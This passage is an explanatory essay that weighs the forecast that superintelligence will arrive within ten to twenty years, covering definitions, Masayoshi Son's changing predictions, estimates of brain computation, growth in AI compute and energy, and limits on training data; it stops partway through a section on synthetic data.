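# Superintelligence within ten to twenty years: how to judge the case for it and the reasons for doubt

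## What the claim says and what would count as its coming true

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans in practically every field. Guesses about when it might appear range from next year to the next century. Some people argue that it will arrive within ten to twenty years because four things are coming together: fast computation, the absorption of huge amounts of data, structures that serve the functions of judgement and emotion, and capable physical machines. Nobody can judge that argument until its main terms are clearly defined, and "superintelligence" is the hardest to define.

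The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a definition in 1997 that is still useful. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creative scientific work. A machine that was brilliant at proving theorems but always misread people would not qualify. A superintelligence could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and the definition leaves open whether it is conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no single person can, but they don't qualify because they are not intellects and one person does better than they do at many tasks. Bostrom's example is that you can't have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

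### Some basic terms

Today's AI systems are models, which are programs that use a very large set of adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time so that the model predicts data better or earns more reward on tasks scored by a person or another program. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. To fix a software fault, for example, an agent might search the code, edit a file, run the tests and try again if they fail.

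Computing power is the number of arithmetic operations that a machine, or a stock of chips, can do per second. Bostrom put the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 trillion operations per second. Developers need computing power to train a model and then to run it, and the more they have for running it, the more copies can work at once.

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Probabilities by date make a better timeline than a single year, which doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Two people might both say "within ten years" even though one gives the milestone a 50% chance by 2036 and the other gives it 95%.

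### The argument in steps

Laid out so that a reader can test each part, the argument goes like this:

1. **Computation.** Developers will have enough computing power to train and run a superintelligence.
2. **Data.** Machines will be able to learn what they need from very large amounts of data. Some people call this data assimilation, which strictly means taking in observations and using them to correct what a system already predicts.
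3. **Judgement and emotion.** Machines will be able to choose what is worth doing, weigh unclear evidence and know when work is good enough. They will also have parts that set priorities, interrupt them or mark options as good or bad, as emotions do in people. None of this implies that the machine feels anything.
4. **Physical machines.** Robots and other equipment will be able to do whatever a superintelligence needs done away from a screen.
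5. **Sufficiency.** Those four things together are enough. Supporters usually leave this premise unspoken.

The conclusion is that superintelligence will arrive within ten to twenty years.

This is a composite, and it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one person. Bostrom's paper comes closest on computing, since much of it estimates when hardware would match the brain. He said a machine that imitates the brain would also need suitable learning rules, a good initial architecture and a rich flow of sensory input from cameras, microphones and touch sensors, perhaps with robot limbs and a speaker to interact with the world. So he covers computation, a good part of data and a little of the physical side, but he doesn't list emotion as a requirement.

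The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, treats coding and "research taste" as the two skills needed to automate the development of AI software. Research taste is judgement applied to research, and it covers choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Taylor (2023), in *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish*, quotes the neuroscientist Christina Maher on emotion. Maher thought AI models still had to learn critical reasoning and an understanding of what emotion is and what prompts it, but understanding emotion is different from having a part that works as emotion does. She was also explaining why human-level AI was unlikely "anytime soon", although she thought machines could probably learn these traits, perhaps faster than people do.

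The sufficiency premise deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Someone can accept the other four and still think that an ingredient is missing. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who expects fast progress, finds two limitations of current systems especially plausible. They may be poor at continuing to learn once in use, and they may need far more data than people do to learn the same thing. The need for more data falls under the data premise, but the difficulty with continued learning doesn't clearly fit under any of the four.

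Refuting one of the four premises would not refute the conclusion, because the argument claims that they are jointly sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary. If a superintelligence appeared in 2035 with nothing resembling emotion, the date would be right, but part of the reasoning would have been unnecessary. None of the premises yields a date until someone attaches a rate of progress to it. If all four are necessary, the date depends on whichever takes longest, and fast chips cannot make up for robots that are not ready until 2050.

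### Masayoshi Son's version

Masayoshi Son, founder and chief executive of the Japanese technology investment group SoftBank, has publicly made a version of this forecast for years. In February 2017 he told a telecoms conference in Barcelona that computers would exceed human intelligence within three decades, and that a computer would by then have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average person (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*).

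By October 2023 Son was using two milestones, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). Definitions of AGI vary, but it roughly means AI that can do almost everything a person can. Bridge reported for Reuters, in *SoftBank CEO Son says artificial general intelligence will come within 10 years*, that Son expected ASI in 20 years and said it would surpass human intelligence by a factor of 10,000. Eight months later, in *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, a letter to SoftBank's shareholders, Son (2024) gave the same factor but put ASI about ten years away. He described it as a network of AGI models that stimulate one another's development.

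In June 2026 he cut the figure again, to two years. He explained that engineers at OpenAI had told him that one model was designing a future one. He also said that he had deliberately kept his earlier estimate of ten years conservative and had privately expected four, as Quartz (2026) reported, citing CNBC.

Taken at face value, Son's forecasts point to 2047, 2043, 2034 and 2028. Over nine years, the expected date became nineteen years earlier.

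Son's definition of AGI changed too. In 2023 he said it would be ten times more intelligent than the sum total of all human intelligence. In the 2024 letter, AGI "will only be as great as any human genius", and Quartz reported that he told shareholders that same month that it would be one to ten times smarter than humans, within three to five years. The 2024 descriptions set a much lower bar, which someone comparing only the dates would miss.

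Son has a large financial interest in superintelligence. When he spoke in Barcelona, he had recently bought the chip designer Arm and was raising a $100 billion investment fund. The 2024 letter to shareholders puts SoftBank's return on Arm at ¥24.6 trillion, when the whole group's net assets were ¥34 trillion, and describes Arm as providing the foundational technology for ASI. A year later, *SoftBank aims to lead artificial super intelligence era* (Tomás, 2025) reported that SoftBank was planning to invest in Stargate, a $500 billion project with OpenAI, Oracle and others to build computing infrastructure. Son expected SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI to reach $64.6 billion by October 2026, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site relaying a report by Japan's Kyodo agency.

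An interest of that size doesn't make a forecast wrong, and it suggests that Son means it. His record is mixed. Bridge notes that his predictions about the mobile internet have largely come true, while those about the Internet of Things have not. His credibility suffers most from his own admission that the number he gave in public was two and a half times the one he believed. *SoftBank's Son says calling AI a bubble is 'an insult'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that later in June 2026 he asked shareholders for another 10 to 15 years. That seems slightly at odds with expecting a vastly superior intellect in two years, though he may simply want the time to profit from it. Son's forecasts are useful as a clear public example of the claim, but they add little to the evidence for any date.

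### What "10,000 times smarter" could measure

It is unclear what the factor of 10,000 multiplies. In his letter, Son refers to "human wisdom" in one place and "humans" in another, while Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, took the comparison to be with the most intelligent person on the planet. Son's 2023 description of AGI requires that intelligence add up across people. If it does, an AGI with ten times the total intelligence of eight billion people would equal 80 billion people. If the baseline for ASI is one person, an ASI would equal only 10,000 people and have one eight-millionth the intelligence of the AGI that was supposed to come before it. So either the baseline for ASI is all of humanity or the numbers are not meant literally.

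Settling the baseline would still leave the unit. Some candidates:

- *IQ.* Test designers set the average score at 100 and fix the spread around it, so a score records where someone stands in a population. Multiplying it makes no more sense than multiplying a finishing position in a race.
- *Speed.* A machine that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would get through a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. This is at least measurable. But a mediocre mathematician with unlimited time may never find the proof that a great one finds in a week.
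- *Numbers.* Ten thousand copies of a human-level system would amount to a large company, which Bostrom expressly excludes. Son's network of AGIs would meet Bostrom's definition only if it worked as a single intellect.
- *Error rates.* Son suggests in the letter that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. Anyone could check that, but it concerns one activity, and a specialised driving system might manage it without being able to do anything else.

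The AI Futures Project defines "much smarter" more carefully, using the gap between the median professional and the best human. An ASI must exceed the best human by twice that gap at virtually all cognitive tasks. For AI researchers, the group expresses this in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent one must be 6 above the best, or 9 above the median. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion would reach that level.

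So nobody could run the test directly, because the people needed for the comparison don't exist, and the group itself has to imagine samples drawn from parallel Earths. The definition is still better than a bare multiple because it specifies what the machine is better at and which people it outperforms.

### Which milestone?

Forecasters who have thought hard about this tend to use more than one milestone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, date two separately. One is a superhuman AI researcher, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The other is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To pass the group's 2025 test for this second milestone, a system placed in the present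 day, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's computing power for AI.

| Milestone | What the machine has to do | Does it include physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace all the human researchers at an AI company | No |
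| Top-expert-dominating AI | Beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
| Superintelligence, by the AI Futures Project's test | Do 95% of remote jobs at a level far above the best human | No |
| Physical superiority as well | Also outdo people at surgery, nursing, building and repair | Yes |

The last row makes the argument from four premises ambiguous. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect, which need not be able to do physical work itself. Under that definition, physical machines matter only as a means, for instance to run experiments or build chips. But if superintelligence must also outdo a surgeon at the operating table, those machines are part of the goal, and the physical premise becomes much harder to satisfy.

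Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Karim, agree on every forecast of fact. Both expect AI to surpass the best AI researchers in 2029 and to be far better than any human at all work done on a computer by 2033. They expect robots to outdo a good electrician or nurse only in 2043. Asked when superintelligence will arrive, Ruth says 2033 and Karim says 2043. Arguing about chips and data wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they differ only about whether the word covers physical work such as rewiring a house. A colleague who shares their forecasts but uses "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the best AI researchers would say 2029.

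Real forecasts have the same problem. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median date for machines to do every task better than people was 2047, but the median date for it to become possible to automate every occupation completely was 2116. It is hard to see how a machine could be better at every task and yet unable to do the jobs those tasks make up, so much of the 69-year gap must come from the wording of the questions.

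Commentators also differ on how capable a system must be to count as superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, meaning a system that can fully automate AI research or perhaps do all digital tasks. That is well short of the lead over the best humans that the AI Futures Project requires. Mowshowitz acknowledges the problem and lists other things whose timing people may be predicting, including AI's impact on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

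### The window from 2036 to 2046

The claim should be judged by Bostrom's definition, with the AI Futures Project's test as a guide to how large a lead counts as "much smarter". Forecasts should give a separate date for machines outdoing people physically. The comparison should be with the best humans working without AI, because people using AI would improve whenever the AI did. The claim comes true once a system exists that can do the work, even if its owner keeps it inside a laboratory and it takes years to affect the rest of the economy.

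Counted from late 2026, "within ten to twenty years" means a deadline of 2036 or 2046. A superintelligence built in 2029 would therefore make the claim true. Judging the claim means estimating the probability that a superintelligence exists by the end of 2036 and the probability that one exists by the end of 2046.

Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecasts that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is reasonable for studying how fast the technology could go. The claim that superintelligence will arrive within ten to twenty years does not include that assumption. If governments agreed to halt development in 2030 and kept to the agreement for twenty years, the claim would be false, even if every engineer involved believed that superintelligence could have been built.

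## Estimating whether there is enough computing power

Forecasters usually estimate how much computing power a human-level mind needs by working out how much processing the brain does. The brain achieves human-level intelligence with that much processing, so a computer that matches its processing rate ought to be fast enough, given the right software. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for superintelligence, so forecasters start from the brain and ask how far beyond it computers could go.

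### Comparing computers with the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the patch of nervous tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it unusually well and can compare it with computer programs that do similar work. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, estimated that a computer would need a billion operations per second to do the retina's job. He multiplied that by ten thousand to get 10 trillion for the whole brain. In 2008 he gave a fuller version of the calculation in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*:

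1. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, about 10 times a second in each. That makes 10 million detections a second.
2. An efficient robot-vision program needs at least 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain weighs about 1,500 grams and the retina's image-processing circuitry 0.02 grams, which is a ratio of 75,000.
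4. Multiplying the two gives 75 trillion instructions a second, which Moravec rounded up to 100 trillion.

His figure for the retina was the same in both years. His brain estimate rose tenfold only because he switched to scaling the retina figure by weight, which assumes that a gram of any brain tissue does as much computing as a gram of retina.

Bostrom counted signals instead. He took 100 billion neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons), and assumed that each synapse carries 100 signals a second, each holding 5 bits of information. The product is about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or a hundred thousand trillion. He thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to stand out from background noise. He got a lower figure, 10¹⁴, using Moravec's method.

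The most thorough attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered four methods. The first, like Bostrom's, estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms. The second, like Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate. The third uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. The fourth, which he discussed only briefly, uses the amount of communication between the brain's parts.

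Carlsmith trusted the first method most, and found figures between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible. He gave less weight to estimates based on the retina, because it differs from the rest of the brain and nobody knows how many operations would reproduce everything the retina does. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, and put the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

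The energy method depends on a physical law, Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, puts that minimum at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and the brain's power consumption at about 10 watts. Dividing the power by the energy per bit shows that the brain can erase at most a few times 10²¹ bits per second. If the brain computes by erasing bits, it can't be doing vastly more computing than that.

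Nvidia's B300, a current AI chip, performs roughly 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. This low-precision format works well for AI models. The chip is three times as fast on 4-bit numbers, which are even less precise. The table uses the 8-bit rate.

| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | B300 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1993 | 10¹³ | 0.002 |
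| Moravec, 2008, and Bostrom's lower figure | 10¹⁴ | 0.02 |
| Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 0.2 |
| Bostrom's upper figure | 10¹⁷ | 22 |
| Carlsmith: under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 220,000 |

Carlsmith stresses that a computer needs more than the capacity to do arithmetic. Bostrom's figures imply 500 trillion synapses, and he thought one byte of memory for each was reasonable. A B300 has 268 gigabytes of usable memory, so storing the synapses would take nearly 1,900 chips, while 22 could do the arithmetic. Bostrom expected speed to be a tighter constraint than memory because computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, but AI chips have far less. The memory estimate is for a synapse-by-synapse copy of a brain, though, and developers don't build AI models that way.

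### How the dates have fared

Bostrom's hardware forecasts were good. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach his lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and his upper figure between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by October 2005, at 260 trillion operations per second. Japan's Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, had passed the upper figure by 2020, at about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

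Human-level AI didn't arrive with either machine. Bostrom hadn't predicted that it would, because he treated software as a separate problem. He made what he called a wild guess that neuroscience would know enough to solve that problem by about 2012. In a 2008 postscript, he noted that no major breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred, and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

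Moravec's record is worse. In 1993 he expected that general-purpose robots able to prepare gourmet meals and tune up cars would arrive between 2000 and 2010, controlled by "reptile-class" computers running at 1,000 million instructions per second. By 2008 an ordinary desktop computer was ten times that fast, but the robots had not appeared. Moravec then predicted that they might arrive by 2010 with "lizardlike" minds running at 20,000 million instructions per second, twenty times his original requirement.

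Moravec's requirement for a human-class robot also rose, from 3 trillion instructions per second in 1993 to 30 trillion in Moravec (1994), *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, and to 100 trillion in 2008. His predicted date stayed at about 2040. When a forecaster can raise the hardware requirement like this, fast hardware progress does little to confirm the forecast.

One explanation for the delay is that running a mind takes much less computing than creating one. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition model that used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and a billion times as many to train. The largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform about 10²⁴ in thirty years, so Grok 4's training took roughly 500 times as many.

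That helps the argument for short timelines in one way, because it explains why AI improved so much only when developers could afford enormous training runs. It also makes any forecast date based on the brain less reliable. If as much computation as 500 human upbringings has not produced a superintelligence, either the brain estimates are far too low or people learn much more efficiently than current models do. Brain comparisons are good evidence that hardware no longer rules out human-level AI, but they are little help in predicting when it will come.

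### How fast the supply is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

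Analysts often measure the world's AI computing power in H100 equivalents, after an older Nvidia chip with a little under half the B300's 8-bit speed. The total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That would be enough arithmetic for about 300,000 human-level minds, even if each needed Bostrom's upper figure of 10¹⁷ operations per second.

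Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An agent on a long task has to keep checking a growing record of what it has done, so its speed depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. These have improved faster than arithmetic speed in newer chips. For example, the B300 has 49% more memory than its predecessor, the B200, but does 8-bit arithmetic at the same speed.

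Companies are also concentrating more of this computing power in single sites, which helps them train larger models. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, from about 100,000 H100 equivalents that September to 760,000 in May 2026. It expected the figure to pass a million in July. A site that size can do more arithmetic than even the last row of the table requires.

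Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest data centre by electrical capacity, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946. These figures are estimates from evidence such as satellite images of cooling equipment, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top two is uncertain. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

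If the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew 2.5-fold a year for ten years, the chips sold in one quarter of 2036 would have about 9,500 times (2.5¹⁰) the computing power of those sold in a quarter today. If growth stayed at 2.5-fold for four years and then fell to 1.4-fold for six, the increase would be about 290 times (39 × 7.5). The two scenarios differ only in the last six years, and both extrapolate from a trend less than three years old. Bostrom thought that Moore's law, the observation that chips double in power every year or two, had little predictive power beyond fifteen years, even though engineers had been watching that trend since 1965.

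### What could hold it back

Electricity needs make the slower path look more realistic. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and this estimate uses 20 as a round figure. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the performance of leading AI supercomputers was growing about 2.5-fold a year while their power needs doubled, so performance per watt rose about 25% a year. If both trends lasted until 2036 and total use grew in step with sales, AI would need about 20,000 gigawatts, nearly six times the average output of all the world's power stations today. On the slower path it would need about 630 gigawatts, roughly a sixth of today's output, which would require a huge but conceivable construction programme.

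A data centre needs a connection to the grid as well as enough electricity generation. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), developers of the largest campuses proposed in 2025 plan to avoid the need for a connection by building their own off-grid supply. Such plans are a poor guide to what will be built, but they suggest that developers expect the wait for a grid connection to be too long.

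Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one unit. Making the processors themselves had little to do with the shortage. New factories can relieve both bottlenecks but take years to build. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

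Money may run short before any of these. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw down savings. Anthropic's spending on computing, nearly $10 billion in that quarter, has been growing about fourfold a year. Another five years at that rate would take it to about $41 trillion a year, more than the current annual output of the American economy. The growth has to slow well before then unless AI makes the economy grow extraordinarily fast.

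People who expect short timelines reply that better chips and algorithms will get more from the same electricity and money. Chips are still far from the physical limit on efficiency. Takahashi estimates that a modern computer uses about 10,000 times the theoretical minimum energy to switch one bit. Algorithms have improved faster than hardware. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If that fall came entirely from better algorithms, then even at the bottom of the range, a company with 2.5 times as much computing power for the same money could do more than 20 times as much work of a given standard after one year.

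This is a good reply to the claim that a chip shortage will stop AI from spreading, but a weaker one to doubts about superintelligence, because those savings apply to things that models can already do. The cost of developing the most capable models has kept rising, and the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power soon, particularly for agents on long tasks, with higher prices for the most capable models even as small, cheap ones catch up with today's best. Limits on supply could plausibly delay superintelligence by some years. They would have to be much tighter than they are now to prevent it until 2046, unless it needs vastly more computing than a brain does.

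### What more computing power buys

A developer can use extra computing power to make a model think faster, run more copies of it or let it make more attempts at a problem. OpenAI combined many copies with many attempts in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September 2026 the company published a computer-checked proof that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. That settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, the best-known list of unsolved questions in mathematics. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Their combined running time was about a century.

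The value of so many attempts depends on how likely each one is to succeed. Suppose 10,000 agents each try once, independently. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If each has a one in a billion chance, it is only 0.001%, and multiplying the number of agents by 9,500 would raise it to about 9%. Real agents do worse when they are copies of one model, because they tend to miss the same things. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easier for a proof that a computer can check than for business strategies, where no program can reliably pick out the best of 10,000.

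How much the agents discovered for themselves is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started with a promising direction, and the result is better evidence of how fast they can carry out an idea than of their ability to find one.

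In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter explains why greater speed and more individuals may not produce superintelligence. He distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence itself rises rapidly far beyond the human level. If a simulated world and everyone in it ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice no change and would be no more intelligent. People are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. If the extra computing power is used to add individuals, each of them stays as limited as before. The group may still invent things sooner, and Hutter allows that it might behave like a more intelligent organism, as an ant colony does. But he sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is.

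Hutter acknowledges that his distinction isn't absolute. A chess program that searches further ahead plays better moves, so in chess more speed does produce more skill, up to the limit of perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a program reaches that limit almost at once, and a faster computer doesn't improve its play. Hutter doubts that people are close to any such limit in the real world, but he can't rule it out.

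The main answer to his objection is that a developer with more computing power can train a better model instead of running the old one faster. Larger training runs have produced more capable models for years. It is harder to judge how much improvement still comes from size, because text prediction by OpenAI's models has recently improved much faster than one would expect from extra computing power alone.

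Hutter also points out that an agent that thinks faster than its surroundings change gets less new information for each thought. It can reflect more on what it has already observed, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. A machine that thought 10,000 times faster than a person could do 27 years' worth of human thinking while it waited a day for a laboratory result. It would soon run out of useful things to think about unless it already knew a great deal.

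## Estimating whether machines can learn enough from data

The second premise concerns learning from very large amounts of data. Some supporters call this data assimilation, a term from weather forecasting, where it has a narrower meaning.

### What data assimilation means

Weather centres run a computer model of the atmosphere that predicts temperature, wind and pressure a few hours ahead. When new measurements come in, forecasters combine them with the prediction instead of replacing it, because instruments have errors too. They give more weight to whichever is usually more accurate.

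Suppose the model predicts 20 degrees for noon and a thermometer then reads 23. Forecasters measure how wrong each source tends to be by its variance, or average squared error. Assume the forecast has a variance of 4, the thermometer has a variance of 1, and their errors are unrelated.

1. The weight on the reading is the forecast's variance divided by the sum of the two variances: 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8.
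2. The new estimate is the forecast plus that share of the difference: 20 + 0.8 × (23 − 20) = 22.4 degrees.
3. The new variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8.

The combined estimate is more reliable than either source alone, and the next forecast starts from it. If the thermometer were poor, with a variance of 36, its weight would be only 0.1 and the estimate would barely move, to 20.3.

The argument for superintelligence needs a looser sense of learning, one that covers learning from text, images, code and experience. This also works by correcting predictions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39 and 50% gives 0.69.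 Training reduces the average loss over trillions of tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about 0.8 of an English word.

Developers call this stage pretraining. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned a reward. For most models, this is the closest thing to learning from experience.

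Weather forecasters use observations to correct their estimate of today's weather without changing the laws of physics in their model. Pretraining needs far more data because the model has to learn the equivalent of those laws from the data too. Pretraining also normally stops before the model is released, while a weather centre takes in observations every day.

### Why machines could learn more than any person

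The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood. Patel (2026) points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. No human specialist has read even a thousandth of that, so a model may connect findings from fields whose experts never read one another's work.

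Machines can also share what they learn. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, compared how much people and computers can compute with how much they can communicate. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, divides operations per second by bits communicated per second:

| | Computing per second | Communication per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 10 billion operations | 1 billion bits | 10 |
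| Person | 10¹⁸ operations | 100 bits | 10¹⁶ |

The figure for human computing is an estimate of what it would take to simulate a brain. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ would lower the human ratio to 10¹³, which is still a trillion times the computer's.

Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion adjustable numbers. If each takes one byte, Lawrence's desktop connection could copy everything such a model has learned in about 11 hours. At 60 bits per second, the maximum Lawrence cites for talking or reading, the same transfer would take 21,000 years. A surgeon with thirty years' experience can pass on only a little of it, so every trainee has to start again.

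Developers can copy a model, but they can't simply merge what two copies learn in different hospitals. They can, however, train the next model on records from both. Lawrence also thinks that people gain something from communicating so slowly, because it forces them to build detailed models of one another. He gives the example of someone who comes home to a partner whose mother is gravely ill and silently makes the partner's favourite hot drink, which the partner understands at once.

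### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) is the standard estimate of the supply. It puts the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure allows for low-quality text and for training on the same text several times. The paper gives an 80% chance that developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

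They have revised their forecast before. In 2022 they expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They then raised their estimate of the stock because carefully filtered web pages had proved as good as books and papers, or better, and because repeating text in training does little harm at first. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier experiments found that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text, but the gains shrink quickly after that.

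In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite yearly growth of 3% in the stock of web text and fourfold in the computing that developers use for pretraining. To test training methods for when computing is plentiful and data scarce, they limited themselves to 200 million tokens. With standard methods, too many passes over the data or too large a model made predictions on new text worse, because the model was memorising. They got better results by penalising large internal numbers up to 30 times as heavily as usual and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. By their estimate, the best combination needed 5.17 times less data than the standard method.

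*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a further gain from also training models on text with random words hidden, which makes memorising harder. Adding this to the heavier penalty had the same effect as using about 1.3 times as much data.

A fivefold saving in data would offset about two years of growth in data needs if training computation keeps growing fivefold a year. When developers increase model size and data together, the data they need grows with the square root of the computation, or about 2.2-fold a year at that rate. This estimate assumes the saving holds for the largest models. Kim and colleagues predict that it persists with more data, but their fivefold figure is for 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the estimated stock.

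So far there is little sign of a data shortage in pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and at a rate of 0.156 a year after that. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and at a rate of 17% a year afterwards. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's loss has been falling too.

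The jump may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commentator gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the jump is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts Ord's explanation but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. The sample is also all code, so it can't show whether models are running short of good material on medicine or diplomacy.

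### Making new training data

Reinforcement learning has already reduced the dependence on human text. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz likewise thinks OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining.

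Patel sees reinforcement learning as a way to manufacture data. The model attempts a task hundreds or thousands of times, a checker picks out the successful attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like them. If the model never succeeds, it has nothing to learn from. Developers therefore first pay experts, at least hundreds for each skill by Patel's account, to provide worked examples and marking schemes. Advertised jobs include turning old documents into polished Word files and writing realistic securities filings. Companies that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year.

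Synthetic data, meaning training material that a computer generates, can also stretch the human supply. An essay on LessWrong, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, describes two recent methods:

- Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in a collection, trained a model to write one from the other, and used it to produce new documents. Adding these gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.
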